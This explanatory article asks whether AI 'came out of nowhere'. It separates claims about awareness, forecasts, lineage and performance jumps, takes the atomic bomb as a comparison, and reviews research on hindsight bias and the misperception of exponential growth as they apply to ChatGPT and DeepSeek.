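# Did AI come out of nowhere? Hindsight, sudden breakthroughs and how to trace where a technology came from

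## Four claims inside "it came out of nowhere"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do things people use intelligence for, such as recognising a face or holding a conversation. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, but much of the public first encountered it after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI put a chatbot called ChatGPT on the web free of charge. Some OpenAI staff had bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account of the launch quoted on a software blog by Willison (2023), and a million came within five days. ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023).

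Many people concluded that modern AI had appeared from nowhere. Others replied that it had been seventy years in the making and was bound to happen. Turner put both sides more mildly in *10 AI milestones of the last 10 years*, an article for the Royal Institution, writing that readers could be forgiven for thinking the leap had "sprung out of nowhere", but that a decade of earlier milestones made it less sudden than it seemed. Nobody can check either view as it stands, because each combines several different claims.

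### The AI terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights determine what the network does, and they are learned in training rather than set by hand. During training, the computer gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

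A language model is a neural network that learns from text, usually by predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) from the words before it. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series for conversation. Human trainers wrote example dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative answers by quality, and OpenAI adjusted the model towards the answers they preferred. According to OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2022), the GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022, months before the public saw ChatGPT.

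Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic computers perform, especially in training. Larger networks and larger text collections need more of it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. In the ImageNet contest, for instance, programs competed to label pictures most accurately.

### What people can mean, and how to check it

Someone who says that ChatGPT came out of nowhere may mean any of four things.

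| Claim | Evidence that settles it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I had not heard of it | Records of attention: surveys, news coverage, numbers of users | Signs that the speaker, or the public in question, already knew of it |
| 2. Nobody forecast it | Dated forecasts | A prediction, specific enough to check, that someone wrote down beforehand |
| 3. Its ideas had no ancestors | Documents and citations | Earlier work that the makers demonstrably drew on |
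| 4. Its performance jumped above the earlier trend | Performance data from before and after | Scores close to where the earlier ones were already heading |

The first claim, that the speaker had not heard of AI before, is often true. In March 2023 Pew Research Center (2023) asked 10,701 American adults how much they had heard about ChatGPT, which had already passed 100 million monthly users. 18% had heard a lot, 39% a little and 42% nothing at all. By early 2025 the share who had heard nothing was still 20%, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025). AI therefore seemed to arrive in late 2022 for some Americans and later, or not yet, for others. Because that date varies so much from person to person, it is not a property of the technology.

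Claim 2 has to be tested against dated forecasts, because people misremember what they expected. A dated forecast is a prediction recorded, with its probability, before the outcome was known. The probability matters as much as the date, because a prediction that something may happen one day can hardly turn out wrong. A single good forecast is enough to refute the literal claim that "nobody forecast it". But among thousands of guesses a few will come true by luck, so it also matters how many informed people expected the thing, and how soon.

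Claim 3 concerns lineage, meaning the earlier ideas, methods and tools that a technology was built from. It requires evidence that each was passed on, such as a citation, a letter or a shared researcher. For example, one of Turner's ten milestones is Sophia, a humanoid robot activated in 2016. Sophia came before ChatGPT and belongs to the same broad field, but that gives no reason to think OpenAI used anything from it.

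To test claim 4, an investigator has to choose a measure, collect several earlier scores, extend their trend and see where the new score falls. A discontinuity is a single jump above the earlier trend, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The result can depend on which measure the investigator chooses.

### Nuclear weapons: four different answers

The atomic bomb is a useful case because some of these claims are true of it and others are not, although they sound inseparable. The people involved also left many written records.

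The bomb depends on nuclear fission. When a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split in two, releasing energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

The idea has a long history that is easy to trace. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) begins with Henri Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity in 1896. In 1919 Ernest Rutherford published experiments in which he broke up nitrogen nuclei by bombarding them. James Chadwick identified the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge in 1932, and in 1934 Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie found they could make ordinary elements radioactive. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome combined the last two discoveries by firing neutrons at one element after another, including uranium. Several laboratories then tried to identify what the uranium had turned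 into. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium, an element from the middle of the periodic table that, according to theory, should not have been there. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split.

Papers and letters document these handovers, so claim 3 is false of the bomb. For the years that follow, Atomic Archive's *The Nuclear Age Begins* lists the main documents, from Meitner and Frisch's 1939 article to President Roosevelt's 1942 correspondence about the project.

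Claim 4 is true of the atomic bomb, at least for explosive power per kilogram. Grace (2020) reports that over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and that the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, from AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote, estimates that the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, though it finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The bomb broke the trend despite half a century of documented physics because earlier explosives used chemical energy, while the physicists were studying a different and far larger store of energy. Their work did not make explosives more powerful until somebody built a device that used it.

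Forecasts are harder to judge, because many people had predicted atomic energy and many had dismissed it. Rutherford's colleague Frederick Soddy wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that mankind would inevitably take atomic energy into its hands, perhaps soon or perhaps in a century, a forecast that no event in his lifetime could have refuted. Rutherford himself, however, told the British Association in September 1933 that hopes of useful energy from the atom were moonshine. New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian reported the remark two days later in *Splitting the Atom* (1933). Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed to grow more remote as knowledge advanced.

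Hardly anybody foresaw fission. When Frisch explained it to Bohr, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" The optimists were counting on better versions of processes they already knew, and Badash and colleagues conclude that no one anticipated a new phenomenon. That may be slightly too strong. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Restricted Data, makes an exception for Ida Noddack, who saw more in Fermi's uranium results than others did.

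Once physicists knew about fission, their forecasts quickly became specific. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that a committee reporting to Roosevelt on 1 November 1939 named an atomic bomb as a possibility. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated that a five-kilogram bomb of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. Their companion paper added that the blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city. Neither the committee nor Frisch and Peierls gave a probability, so these weren't full dated forecasts, but they were specific and came years before the bomb was built. Claim 2 was therefore close to true of the bomb in 1937 but false by 1940.

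The last claim is about attention. Newspapers were writing about the atomic bomb in 1939. Badash and colleagues trace the first printed link between fission and explosives to the magazine *Science News Letter* on 11 February, a few weeks after the discovery of fission became public. By May the *New York Times* was telling readers that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would wipe out New York City. Coverage then died down as war news displaced it, and by mid-1940 American physicists were holding back their papers. On 28 June 1943 the US Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* notes that the office had no legal power to compel them.

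An American who read the newspapers closely in 1944 was therefore less likely to learn about atomic bombs than one who had read them in 1939, even though the work had since grown into a project that would cost two billion dollars. In August 1945, "I had never heard of it" must have been true for many people, but it was a poor guide to what physicists had been doing.

### The puzzle

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was beforehand. Psychologists have measured it in many experiments. It cannot by itself explain why so many people thought ChatGPT came out of nowhere, because it should make them look back and think the signs were plain.

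People make two different errors here. One is to treat their own ignorance as a fact about the technology. They notice that claim 1 is true ("I had not heard of it") and conclude that the technology was also unforeseen, had no precursors and departed from the trend (claims 2, 3 and 4). This error does not involve hindsight.

People who reply that it was always coming make the other error. They see that claim 3 is false, because the ideas had ancestors, and conclude that claim 2 must also be false, because anyone paying attention could have seen where those ideas led. Hindsight bias does apply here. The conclusion doesn't follow, since the atomic bomb also had well-documented ancestors and the world's best physicists still did not foresee fission. It is easy to make this error while correcting the first. A list of milestones correctly shows that ChatGPT had predecessors, but whoever compiled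 it knew the outcome and left off most of the work that led nowhere.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, shows how strong the pull of hindsight can be. In 1934, more than four years before anyone knew of fission, he applied for a patent on a chain reaction carried by neutrons and had it kept secret. Popular histories present this as the moment he foresaw the bomb. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein examines the patent's text and finds it much less clear. Szilard did not know of any element that would sustain the reaction. His worked example used carbon and beryllium, and it relied on neutrons travelling in bound pairs, which nobody had observed. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed it.

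A reader of the blog objected that Rutherford had proposed paired neutrons in 1920, so the idea was hardly eccentric. That is a fair defence of Szilard's reputation, but it does not make the scheme workable. Wellerstein replied that the patents look much cleverer once later readers ignore the parts that were wrong.

Szilard's own conduct supports the less dramatic reading. In the last days of 1938, after he had moved to New York, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the secret patent, and asked to withdraw it because the latest element he had hoped would work had failed. Hahn and Strassmann had found the barium that same month, but Szilard had not yet heard. About four weeks later, after learning of fission, he cabled London to disregard the letter.

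## Why a breakthrough looks sudden to a newcomer

Hindsight bias should have made ChatGPT look predictable to the people who first came across it in late 2022, but many of them felt they could not have seen it coming. Psychologists have found several habits of judgement that could explain why. These habits affect people differently, depending partly on how much of the earlier technology they had seen.

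### No earlier example comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall.

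In one of their studies, 152 people judged whether each of the consonants K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that first place was twice as common. It is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K as the third letter. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in another version of the study.

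In another study, volunteers listened to a recording of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. Of the 99 people who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 picked the sex with the very famous names, which was always the smaller group. Other listeners tried to write down the names, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

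Someone who began paying attention to AI in December 2022 is in much the same position as those listeners. They know the famous name, ChatGPT, but either never heard the names of earlier language models or can't recall them, so it is natural to conclude that there weren't any. They had probably already used products of the same research, such as machine translation, under other names.

The experiments support this reading only up to a point, because they concern things that can be counted, like words and names, and a technology arrives only once. Tversky and Kahneman extended their idea to one-time events by argument rather than experiment. They suggested that people try to imagine a story leading to the event, and treat the event as nearly impossible if no reasonable story comes to mind. Their best illustration is a study by the geographer Robert Kates of people managing land that floods.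 He found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses these managers thought worth worrying about, and described them as "very much prisoners of their experience".

You can test whether availability explains someone's surprise at ChatGPT by asking them to name an earlier computer program that could write or hold a conversation, and only then giving examples. Availability is a good explanation if they could name none and the examples make ChatGPT seem less sudden. It is a poor one if they could list several and were startled anyway.

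### Growth that doubles

Tversky and Kahneman also tested how people estimate the result of a process from its early steps. They gave people five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median answer was 2,250 among the 87 people who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among the 114 who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Five seconds is too short to finish the multiplication, so people work out the first few steps and guess from there, and those steps give little idea of how large the result will be.

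Exponential growth, which means growth by the same factor in every period, causes the same trouble. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of numbers or a graph and asked them to continue it by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar summarise the result in a formula in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the true series multiplies by e^b each year, where e is about 2.718 and b sets the speed, people continue it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb), where α is usually close to 1. For most people β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs, so they took account of about a fifth of the exponent at best.

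Timmers and Wagenaar give the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the growth rate b is 1 and the correct prediction for 1980 is 22,026. If α is 1, the formula implies that people who see the numbers would guess about 400, and people who see a graph would guess about 180.

The 1975 study is weak evidence on its own. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it seriously flawed and complains that researchers increasingly cite it anyway. But newer work has found the effect again. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy.

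Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 Swiss students in late March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. Some read that a country had 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day, and estimated without a calculator how many there would be after 30 days. The answer is about a million. Their median guess was 15,000, and 90% of them guessed too low. Others read that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median guess was 256,000.

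The remaining students estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. Their median answer was 30 days, the correct figure, however the question described the growth. So the error depends heavily on what people are asked to estimate. People are bad at picturing how big a growing quantity will get, but they may be quite good at judging when it will reach a given size.

A quantity that doubles every year can seem to appear suddenly if nobody notices it until it reaches some threshold. Seven years before the crossing, it is at 1/128 of the threshold, or about 0.8%. If the growth began twenty years before the crossing, the quantity spent the first thirteen of them below 1%. An observer who expects it to grow by the same amount each year will be badly wrong for most of this time.

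| Years before the crossing | Share of the threshold reached | Years still to go, if every year adds what the last one did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8% | 254 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 62 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |

Three years before the crossing, for example, the quantity has just risen from 6.25% to 12.5%. At 6.25 points a year, the remaining 87.5 points would take 14 years, but they take three because the quantity doubles every year. The series has no discontinuity, since its rate of growth never changes.

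One way to check for this cause is to redraw the record on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the page stand for multiplication by the same factor. Steady exponential growth then becomes a straight line. If the line stays straight through the supposed breakthrough, the growth rate didn't change, and the breakthrough looked sudden because the observer expected less growth. If the line still has a step in it, something else happened. In the experiment in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted the course of an epidemic from graphs. Their predictions fell furthest short on ordinary scales and late in the epidemic, and came much closer on logarithmic scales. Collecting a longer record doesn't seem to help, according to the experiments in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

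Inverting the series, so that it falls instead of rising, does help people extend it. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and about a quarter of the students extended them correctly. For a technology, the equivalent would be to plot the falling cost of doing one fixed task.

This explanation covers fewer cases than writers on AI tend to assume. It applies only to quantities that grew exponentially. The computing power used to train the largest models did, but a test score cannot do so for long because it stops at 100%. The explanation also applies only to people who were following the technology. A programmer who tried GPT-3 in 2021 and expected slightly better versions could have misjudged the growth, and so could a professional forecaster, but a person who had never heard of GPT-3 was not estimating its growth at all.

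People may remember exponential growth as gentler than it was. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their answers formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Misjudging growth therefore makes the next step surprising, but afterwards it makes the growth look steadier than it was. This may lead people who followed AI for years to think it was always coming.

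### When "not yet" becomes "yes"

Many people judge a technology by whether it can do something they want. A translation program may get a little better every year, but a traveller mostly cares whether it can get them through a conversation with a landlord. If it can't for years and then one year it can, the gradual improvement looks to them like a sudden breakthrough.

Researchers have measured this effect with climate data. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), some participants saw records of whether a lake had frozen and others saw records of temperature. Among the 799 participants in the main experiments, the freezing records increased the perceived impact of climate change by 0.40 of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the work on a research blog, people who saw the lake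 chart also thought that the temperature had changed more, and the result held with real measurements. Follow-up experiments and a computer model of the judgements suggested that this happens because yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift.

There is some evidence that people also discount the improvements that come before a breakthrough. *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* covers fourteen experiments with 10,556 adults, who tended to dismiss partial improvements as "all the same" if they fell short of a complete change. People seem to have talked about chatbots in a similar way before 2022, but the parallel is loose. Participants dismissed partial gains largely because they thought whoever was making them wasn't serious about reform, and few people dismissed early chatbots for that reason.

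The lake experiments come closest to testing how sudden a change feels, but they were not about AI. No published experiment appears to have measured how sudden an advance in AI seemed to people, or to have varied what they knew beforehand to see whether the feeling changed. The explanations here are therefore inferred from studies of other subjects. The inferences are reasonable, but nobody knows how much of the reaction to ChatGPT each explanation accounts for.

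A small, inexpensive experiment could test this directly. Researchers could show half of a few hundred volunteers a dated list of earlier language models, then ask everyone how sudden ChatGPT was. If the people who saw the list rated it as less sudden, that would support the availability explanation. The researchers would also have to ask how predictable ChatGPT had been, because the list might also encourage hindsight bias.

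### The model and the product

The history of ChatGPT shows that a technology can become convenient to use months after the technical work is done. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and began offering the model to developers the next month, through a waiting list that it dropped in November 2021. In January 2022 it gave developers InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. Until then, using one of these models meant opening a developer's account and paying by the amount of text once the free credit ran out.

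ChatGPT came out in November 2022, was free and looked like a messaging app. The model behind it was already months old, so the technology existed before most people noticed it. OpenAI's own staff placed low bets on how many users it would attract in its first week, which suggests that they too misjudged how much the free, familiar format would matter.

Language models received a little public attention before ChatGPT. In September 2020 the Guardian printed an opinion article that its editors had assembled from several drafts by GPT-3. More than two years before ChatGPT, its readers had a chance to learn that a computer could write passable newspaper prose.

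Awareness then took years to spread, as the Pew surveys showed, and use kept growing for even longer. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Attention grew gradually, but each person remembers AI arriving when it reached them.

Search records can make a breakthrough look more sudden than it was. Google Trends, a free tool that charts how often people search for a term, sets the highest point on each chart to 100 and scales everything else to it. On a chart of "GPT-3" and "ChatGPT" together, the interest of 2020 almost disappears because the later peak is so much larger, just as an ordinary scale hides early exponential growth. A chart of "ChatGPT" alone is more misleading, since nobody could search for the name before the product had it. A fairer method is to chart "GPT-3" by itself for 2020 to 2022,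 and to use a general term such as "chatbot" for the longer period.

The sign of a packaging effect is that the public notices an ability some time after it first existed, and just after a change in price, access or design.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

The same pattern appeared two years later, and investors were among those surprised. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of a hedge fund, set up the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2023. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and let anyone download it. By 27 January DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. That day the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly 600 billion dollars, because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of its chips.

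The press treated the event as a shock. Newspapers repeated American investor Marc Andreessen's remark that R1 was AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. The comparison also fits in another way, because the Soviet Union had announced its plan for a satellite two years earlier, in 1955.

DeepSeek had also made its progress public before it released R1. In February 2024 it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the training method it later used for R1. In May it released a model called V2 at such a low price that larger Chinese companies cut theirs. It showed a preview of R1 on 20 November, two months before the release. V3, the model it built R1 on, came out on 26 December with a long technical report.

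Some of the surprise was justified. R1 matched a leading OpenAI model on several tests of mathematics and programming, and nobody outside the company could check that before its release on 20 January. But the markets fell a week later, with no new model in between. The app had climbed the charts during that week, which suggests that investors were responding to attention as much as to the technology.

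The training cost, a little under 5.6 million dollars, alarmed them most. DeepSeek had calculated it in the V3 report by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of two dollars an hour. The report had been public for a month, and in it DeepSeek said that the figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

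## Why the same breakthrough looks obvious afterwards

Peddie (2026) traces the roots of AI back more than five decades through games, graphics, speech and machine vision, correcting the impression that it suddenly arrived with ChatGPT. His article, *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, appeared on the blog of the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH on 14 July 2026. "Looking back," he writes, "the path seems remarkably logical."

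Peddie sums up the whole story as a steady progression, but several of his own facts don't fit that description. He says that each generation often had no idea where the work was leading. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, because she thought computer vision needed far more data. Peddie comments that her view "now looks obvious", although it went against much of the field's practice at the time. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a margin that, he says, "shocked the field". The path looks logical to Peddie because he knows where it led, which researchers in 2012 did not.

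### Reading the ending first

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff was the first to study this kind of judgement by experiment. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), he gave Israeli students short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read a false ending.

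Among the English-speaking students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. A Gurkha victory, which did not happen, got 21.3% from students who read no ending and 38.4% from those told it had happened. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, which allowed 24 comparisons of this kind. In all 24, students who had read an ending thought it more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an ending raised students' estimates most when the outcome had seemed unlikely, so hindsight may especially distort how people judge unexpected breakthroughs.

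The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who read that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for students who read no ending and 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won. People who write histories of AI face the same temptation. Programmable graphics chips look like a decisive step to anyone who knows that neural networks ended up running on them.

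Fischhoff called the sense that what happened had to happen "creeping determinism", to distinguish it from the conscious philosophical belief that everything is determined. In his experiments, only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. The others thought that something else could have happened, but considered it less likely than students who did not know the ending did.

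Raising the estimate could be reasonable, since a British victory is some evidence that the British were strong. Fischhoff accepted that students might be learning from the ending, so he ran two further experiments to find out whether people could set it aside. In one, 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as if they had not known it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know it. In the other, students guessed how people at other universities, who had not read an ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so asking people to ignore the outcome made little difference.

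Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures, in 2024 and 2025, both came from studies that also looked at depressive symptoms, and the 2025 team concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the 2021 paper also repeated an early experiment on how knowing a result affects judgements about the future, and found an effect of 0.40 among 608 people.

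The evidence for hindsight bias goes beyond one experiment. By 2007, when Blank, Musch and Pohl published *Hindsight Bias*, an overview of the field, researchers had pooled the earlier studies in two meta-analyses. The later one, by Guilbault and colleagues in 2004, put the average effect at 0.39 of a standard deviation. This means, roughly, that the average person who knows an outcome rates it as more likely than do about 65% of people who don't know it.

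A shift of ten points is a moderate effect. It makes a long shot look like a fair chance, but not a certainty. People who say that ChatGPT was bound to happen are claiming much more than Fischhoff's typical student did, so hindsight bias of average size does not fully explain their claim.

### Predictions that people remember

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied real predictions. Just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

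Too many of the events they had originally rated as very unlikely took place, but almost none of the events they remembered rating as unlikely did. Someone who remembers hardly ever being wrong has no reason to forecast more carefully.

Psychologists can study hindsight bias with the memory design, in which a person makes a judgement, learns the outcome and then tries to recall the original judgement. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and later remembers guessing 80. Researchers compare this with her memory of guesses to which she never learned the answer, to separate hindsight bias from ordinary forgetting.

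In the hypothetical design, a person learns that a piano has 88 keys without guessing first, then says what she would have guessed if she had not known. The researchers compare her answer with those of people who really didn't know. Fischhoff used this design when he told students to ignore the ending.

Both designs are hard to use on ChatGPT now. Few people wrote down what they expected from chatbots before November 2022, and a comparison group who have never heard of ChatGPT would be hard to find. Someone who says in 2026 that they had expected something like it may be sincere, but their word is weak evidence. Dated forecasts are a much better check than memory.

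Blank and colleagues describe studies in which people judged when a blurred image became clear enough to recognise. Once they knew what it showed, they thought they had recognised it much earlier than they really had. People who know ChatGPT may look at a clumsy language model from 2018 in the same way and wonder why nobody recognised what it would become.

### "I said so", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

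Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three levels, which matter here because each calls for different evidence.

| Level | What the person believes | An AI example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | "I said it would happen" | In 2021 an engineer told friends that a convincing chatbot was ten years away. She now remembers saying three. | Her messages from 2021 |
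| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | A columnist argues that with fast chips and a web full of text, somebody was bound to make ChatGPT. | The other outcomes that were still possible at the time |
| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | An investor says he knew what was coming as soon as he read the GPT-3 paper in 2020. | What he wrote or bought in 2020 |

Memory distortion concerns what a person said, inevitability concerns the state of the world, and foreseeability concerns the person's belief in their own ability to predict events. Roese and Vohs arrange these levels as a ladder with foreseeability at the top. They argue that people who think they foresaw an event will tend to think it was inevitable too, but people who think it was inevitable need not think they foresaw it. Von der Beck's doctoral dissertation, *I knew it all along* (2018), separates the lower two levels further.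 She points out that a voter can remember her own wrong prediction perfectly and still be convinced that the election could only have gone one way.

People can think an event was inevitable and also that they could not have foreseen it. Blank and Nestler found this combination in a 2006 study of how people looked back on Leipzig's candidacy for the Olympics. One person can say without contradiction that "ChatGPT came out of nowhere" and that "it was always coming" if the first means "I could not have known" and the second means "it had to happen". Roese and Vohs warn that few experiments have yet separated the levels of hindsight bias, so it is not clear how often people combine them.

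### How an explanation removes the surprise

How surprise affects hindsight bias depends on whether people can explain the outcome. Roese and Vohs report that a surprising outcome can increase the bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. Von der Beck adds that people who look for causes and find none that are good enough show no bias.

She explains this process with a theory by the psychologists Nestler, Blank and von Collani. When people learn that something has happened, they want to understand why, so they search their memory and other sources for earlier events that could have caused it. Because they know the outcome, they mostly look for events that would lead to it, and they give those more weight than events that pointed elsewhere. They then join the events into a chain of causes. The chain leads to the known outcome because they chose events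 that would lead there, but they experience it as a discovery about the past.

Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Yopchick and Kim that shows how much the links matter. People read about a fictional battle between Hutu and Tutsi forces and estimated how likely each side's victory would seem to somebody who did not know the result. Those who read that the Hutu had won and had better disciplined troops showed hindsight bias. Those who read that the Hutu had won and had started the battle by marching west, which does not explain the victory, showed no bias. When people read that the Hutu were better disciplined but the Tutsi had won, the bias reversed, and they thought a naive reader would have expected a Hutu victory even more strongly.

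This plausibly explains why so many people did not find ChatGPT predictable in 2022. Newcomers knew of no earlier events that would have made it look likely. Once they read about ImageNet, graphics chips and GPT-3, they knew of possible causes. A good popular history can therefore make ChatGPT seem inevitable to people who once thought it came out of nowhere, and a better story is likely to have a stronger effect. Nobody seems to have followed the same people from 2022 onwards to see whether their views changed in this way, so this remains an inference from experiments on other topics.

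Von der Beck ran four studies on written accounts and found that writers with more hindsight bias produced more biased texts, and that reading a biased article could increase the reader's own bias. Her work follows a 2017 study in which Oeberst and colleagues compared versions of Wikipedia articles written before and after the events. In a few articles, mainly on disasters, the later version made the event look more foreseeable and more likely.

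Careful sourcing does not prevent hindsight bias. Von der Beck notes that a Wikipedia author can write neutrally and use only verifiable sources, yet choose sources that all support one explanation because the author never thought to look for others. Working together may not help either, since groups in earlier studies showed at least as much hindsight bias as individuals.

Peddie's article is open to the same criticism, even if every date in it is right. His table of milestones goes from programmable graphics hardware through ImageNet and the 2012 contest to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Every entry is something that worked. Historians call an account written this way Whig history. Fischhoff compared it to solving a maze backwards, because someone who starts at the exit may never notice where a person coming from the entrance could have got lost.

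An explanation can even produce the bias before anyone knows what happened. In two other studies by von der Beck, people who had only a plausible guess about an event showed about as much bias as people who knew the outcome. A confident guess about why a new AI system works could therefore make the system look predictable, even if the guess later proves wrong.

### "I could never have known"

Some people do the opposite and play down how foreseeable an event was. Roese and Vohs explain this partly by self-esteem. People who had control over a situation that went badly would be admitting a mistake if they said it was foreseeable, so they find it comforting to believe "I never could have seen it coming." Bystanders have no mistake to excuse and can flatter themselves by saying they knew. Supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu, who could do little about his defeat in Israel's 1999 election, found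 the result more predictable afterwards than his opponents did.

A fund manager who lost money on Nvidia shares in January 2025 had a motive to call DeepSeek unforeseeable, because otherwise they would have to admit missing a technical report that had been public for a month. The head of a company that lost customers to ChatGPT has a similar motive. Both may still be right, but an investigator should give less weight to what they say afterwards than to what they wrote at the time.

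Self-esteem explains the reaction of only a few of the people who thought ChatGPT came from nowhere, since most newcomers had no past decision to defend. The reversed bias in the battle experiment may explain more of these reactions. Before 2022, many people knew chatbots mainly as customer service programs that misunderstood simple questions. That experience gave them reason to doubt that a good chatbot was coming, and it may have made ChatGPT seem even less likely afterwards than it had before. People who had never used a chatbot lacked even that evidence and could simply have been surprised.

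### Was the invention obvious?

The same problem arises in patent law. In the United States, an inventor can get a patent only if the invention would not have been obvious, at the time of the application, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The patent examiners, judges and jurors who decide this already know what the invention is. Whether an invention was obvious is a slightly different question from whether anyone forecast it, because experts may not bother to predict something obvious. But these judgements have legal consequences, and researchers have measured how hindsight affects them.

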